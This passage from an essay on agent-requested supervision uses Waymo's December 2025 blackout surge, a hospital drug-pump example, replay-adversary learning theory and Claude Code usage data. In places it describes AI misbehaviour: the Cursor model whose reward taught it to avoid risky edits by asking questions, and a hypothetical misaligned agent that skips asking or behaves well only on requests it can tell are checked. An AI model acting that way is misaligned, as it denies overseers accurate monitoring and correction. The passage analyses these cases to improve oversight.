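In Plaut and colleagues' theorems, the mentor always answers before the learner has to act. The theorems limit the total number of questions but not how many arrive at once, so mentors who can handle the average load can still receive more questions in one morning than they can answer in time.

At the earlier budget of about 32 questions a day, a pharmacist who takes five minutes per answer spends under three hours a day answering them. But suppliers sometimes change the concentration of a common drug, and 60 unfamiliar requests could then arrive evenly over one hour. The pharmacist can answer only 12 an hour, so the last patient would wait about four hours, even though the month's total number of questions would rise by only 6%.

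Questions are also likely to cluster right after release, when the pump has few past answers to rely on. In the earlier budget, up to about 2,300 questions came from unfamiliar cases and wrong proposals, and most of them could fall within the first few days. A hospital should have extra staff available then and avoid installing all its pumps on the same day.

#### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars had this problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The agents don't watch the cars continuously and respond only to requests from them.

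In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops involved dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers also caused some. The cars handled most intersections, crossing more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

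The median one-way delay on the connection between a car and a US-based human agent is about 150 milliseconds. That delay is a poor guide to how long a car waits for an answer when the agents are busy. A designer needs to measure the time from question to answer during a surge, including the wait for a free agent.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and afterwards began adapting them to a larger fleet. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. One human judgment can then replace hundreds of nearly identical answers. A hospital could similarly let all its pumps share one record of the pharmacist's answers. Once the pharmacist has answered one request about the new concentration, each waiting pump can repeat the distance test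 and may no longer need to ask. But one wrong answer would then affect every pump.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has enough remote staff to answer its cars' requests for help. After the power cut, US Senator Ed Markey sent seven driverless-vehicle companies 14 questions about their remote assistance, according to a report from his office. None of the seven disclosed how often remote staff step in, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders can't check whether the cars are becoming more self-sufficient, as the theorems would require.

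### What the system does while it waits

Plaut recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing, and Waymo's cars did roughly that. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request assistance when they are unsure. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

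Stopping is usually safe for one car, but it can become dangerous when many cars do it at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Stranded cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents. The agency says it can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

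Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car independently. The mentor theorems have the same limitation because they cover one learner at a time. A designer therefore has to check whether the fallback remains safe if every copy of the system uses it at once. If 60 pumps switch to a low maintenance rate together, the nurses may not have time to check on all 60 patients.

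The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline, which first responders would use to report an emergency. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed both the hotline and the remote agents' answers, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. A hospital should give staff a separate way to reach people who can override a pump and who don't also handle the pumps' routine requests.

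The SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans and test them with city agencies. The pump's designer could run a similar drill before release by having many simulated pumps send requests at once and recording what happens to the patients who wait longest.

### Whether the mentor is good enough to be the standard

Low regret guarantees safety only if the mentor is safe, and a case in Austin, Texas, shows how a mentor can fail. According to a US National Transportation Safety Board report, a Waymo car stopped in January 2026 and asked a remote agent whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still extended, but there was no crash.

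The car asked at the right moment and followed the answer, so its regret for this decision would be zero. Waymo's cars may reject the advice they receive, but the learner in the theorems always follows it. That learner would also store the wrong answer and could later rely on it to pass similar buses without asking.

Even a careful mentor, such as a pharmacist who is wrong once in 1,000 answers, would give about 34 wrong answers over the earlier budget of about 33,900 questions, and the regret bound doesn't include these errors. Before release, the hospital can estimate the error rate by sending the same cases to several pharmacists who don't see each other's answers. Comparing their answers also shows whether they follow one consistent policy, as the theorems require, but it won't reveal errors they all make.

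A mentor's policy can also change as trust in the system grows. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic thinks they still supervise it, but differently.

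Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people can step in when necessary. That is reasonable for software, which people can test and correct before they release it. Stepping in after a pump has delivered a fatal dose is too late, so the pump still needs a person's answer before it acts.

### Learning from its own past decisions

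A system that keeps learning may mistake its own earlier decisions for the mentor's. Suppose the hospital's database lists every accepted dose but not whether the pharmacist or the pump accepted it. If the pump trains on this database, it may relearn its old errors. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 33–46% of crowd workers who had agreed to write summaries pasted a language model's output instead.

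One model of the problem uses a replay adversary. In each round, the learner commits to a complete rule and then receives an input with a label. The label is either correct or the one that an earlier rule of the learner's would have given, and the learner can't tell which. A mistake counts only if the label is correct and the learner's current rule gives a different one.

This adversary defeats the halving pump with 1,000 possible limits:

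1. The pump's first rule accepts doses up to 0.5. The adversary correctly labels 0.5 unsafe.
2. The pump's second rule accepts doses up to 0.25. Its first rule would have accepted 0.3 and its second refuses it, while the true limit may still lie on either side of 0.3.
3. From the next round on, the adversary always presents 0.3 with the label that contradicts the pump's current rule. Either label could be a copy, so the pump learns nothing.
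4. At the end, the adversary picks a limit that makes the more frequent of the two labels correct. The pump was therefore wrong in at least half of these rounds.

Dmitriev and colleagues call such inputs a trap region. They prove that a learner whose total mistakes grow more slowly than the number of rounds can't create one in the first half of the run.

The cautious pump never creates one, because it changes its limit only when a dose it would refuse comes with the label "safe". All its earlier rules refused that dose too, so the label can't be a copy. With replayed labels, the pump therefore still makes at most 999 needless refusals against any adversary and about log T expected mistakes on independent requests. No learner can improve on the first bound by more than a constant factor against a replay adversary.

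For a general class, the number of mistakes depends on what Dmitriev and colleagues call the Extended Threshold dimension:

1. Choose any set of inputs and swap the two labels on them in every rule.
2. For every group of rules, add the rule that accepts only what all of them accept.
3. Find the longest threshold pattern in the enlarged class.
4. Repeat this for every possible choice in the first step and take the smallest result.

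The best mistake bound equals this number up to a constant factor. Both can be arbitrarily large even when the Littlestone dimension is constant, so a class that is easy to learn from reliable labels can be very hard to learn from a contaminated record. The Littlestone dimension also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A pump that accepts every dose at first and lowers its limit after "unsafe" labels has a similar mistake bound, but all its mistakes are overdoses.

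A designer can easily fix this before release by making each record show who made the decision. The pump can then ignore its own decisions, and the halving algorithm's bound of nine mistakes applies again. Labels from outside sources, such as crowd workers, are harder to trace.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm already stores only the mentor's answers, and the distance test depends on this. Suppose the pharmacist has approved 0.3200, and the pump may apply that answer to any value within 0.001 of it. If the pump also stored its own decisions, it could accept 0.3209, then use that decision to accept 0.3218, and so on. After 100 steps it would accept 0.41, although the pharmacist never approved anything above 0.32.

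### Whether the system asks by design or by habit

Plaut and colleagues' proofs apply to an algorithm that is programmed to ask a question whenever the distance test or the coin toss requires one. They do not cover a model that has learned to ask through training, which can also make the model ask more or less often.

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model, for example, depended on the edits it made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Without that correction, they say, the model would have made far fewer edits. A reward that penalized each question could instead teach a model to guess.

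Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. These findings suggest that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Counting questions doesn't show whether a model asks well, which the benchmarks in the previous section test more directly.

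Frequent retraining makes such tests harder to keep up to date. Releasing a version every five hours means nearly five a day, and the previous section's check for rare failures needed about 3,000 cases per version. Cursor runs automated evaluations before each release. A hospital whose pump learned this quickly would also have to automate its test of when the pump asks, or keep training from changing the rule for asking.

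A separate program can apply that rule. It can send a random 3% of requests to the pharmacist, whatever the model proposes, and run its own distance test on the rest. The random checks also measure how often the model is wrong. If the model agrees with the pharmacist on all 960 requests checked in a month, its error rate that month was probably below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This is only a measurement, not a guarantee, because the theorem also requires a learner with a useful mistake bound, which neural networks in ordinary use don't have.

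### Objections to agent-requested supervision

Plaut calls this general approach agent-requested supervision and answers three objections to it. One is that a few people can't answer questions from very many agents. Plaut accepts that asking becomes impractical at some ratio of agents to people, but argues that nobody should release agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. Since commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, Plaut also studies agents that act cautiously without help. The power cut suggests that the ratio alone is a poor guide, because a staff that is large enough on most days can be far too small when many agents meet the same problem.

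Another objection is that this is just scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or difficult for them to check directly. Plaut replies that scalable oversight usually relies on the overseer to find problems, whereas here the agent finds them and asks for help. This saves the overseer's time, but the overseer never hears about a problem the agent misses. Since current agents miss many, a hospital would still need some checks that don't depend on the pump asking for help.

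The most serious objection is that a misaligned agent may not ask. Plaut replies that the method belongs in training. This reply depends on making the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that asking helps it find out what people want. An agent that has confidently learned the wrong objective has no such reason to ask. Random checks by a separate program would still cover that agent, but if it could tell which requests were going to the pharmacist, it might behave well only on those. The program should therefore record the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to send the request.
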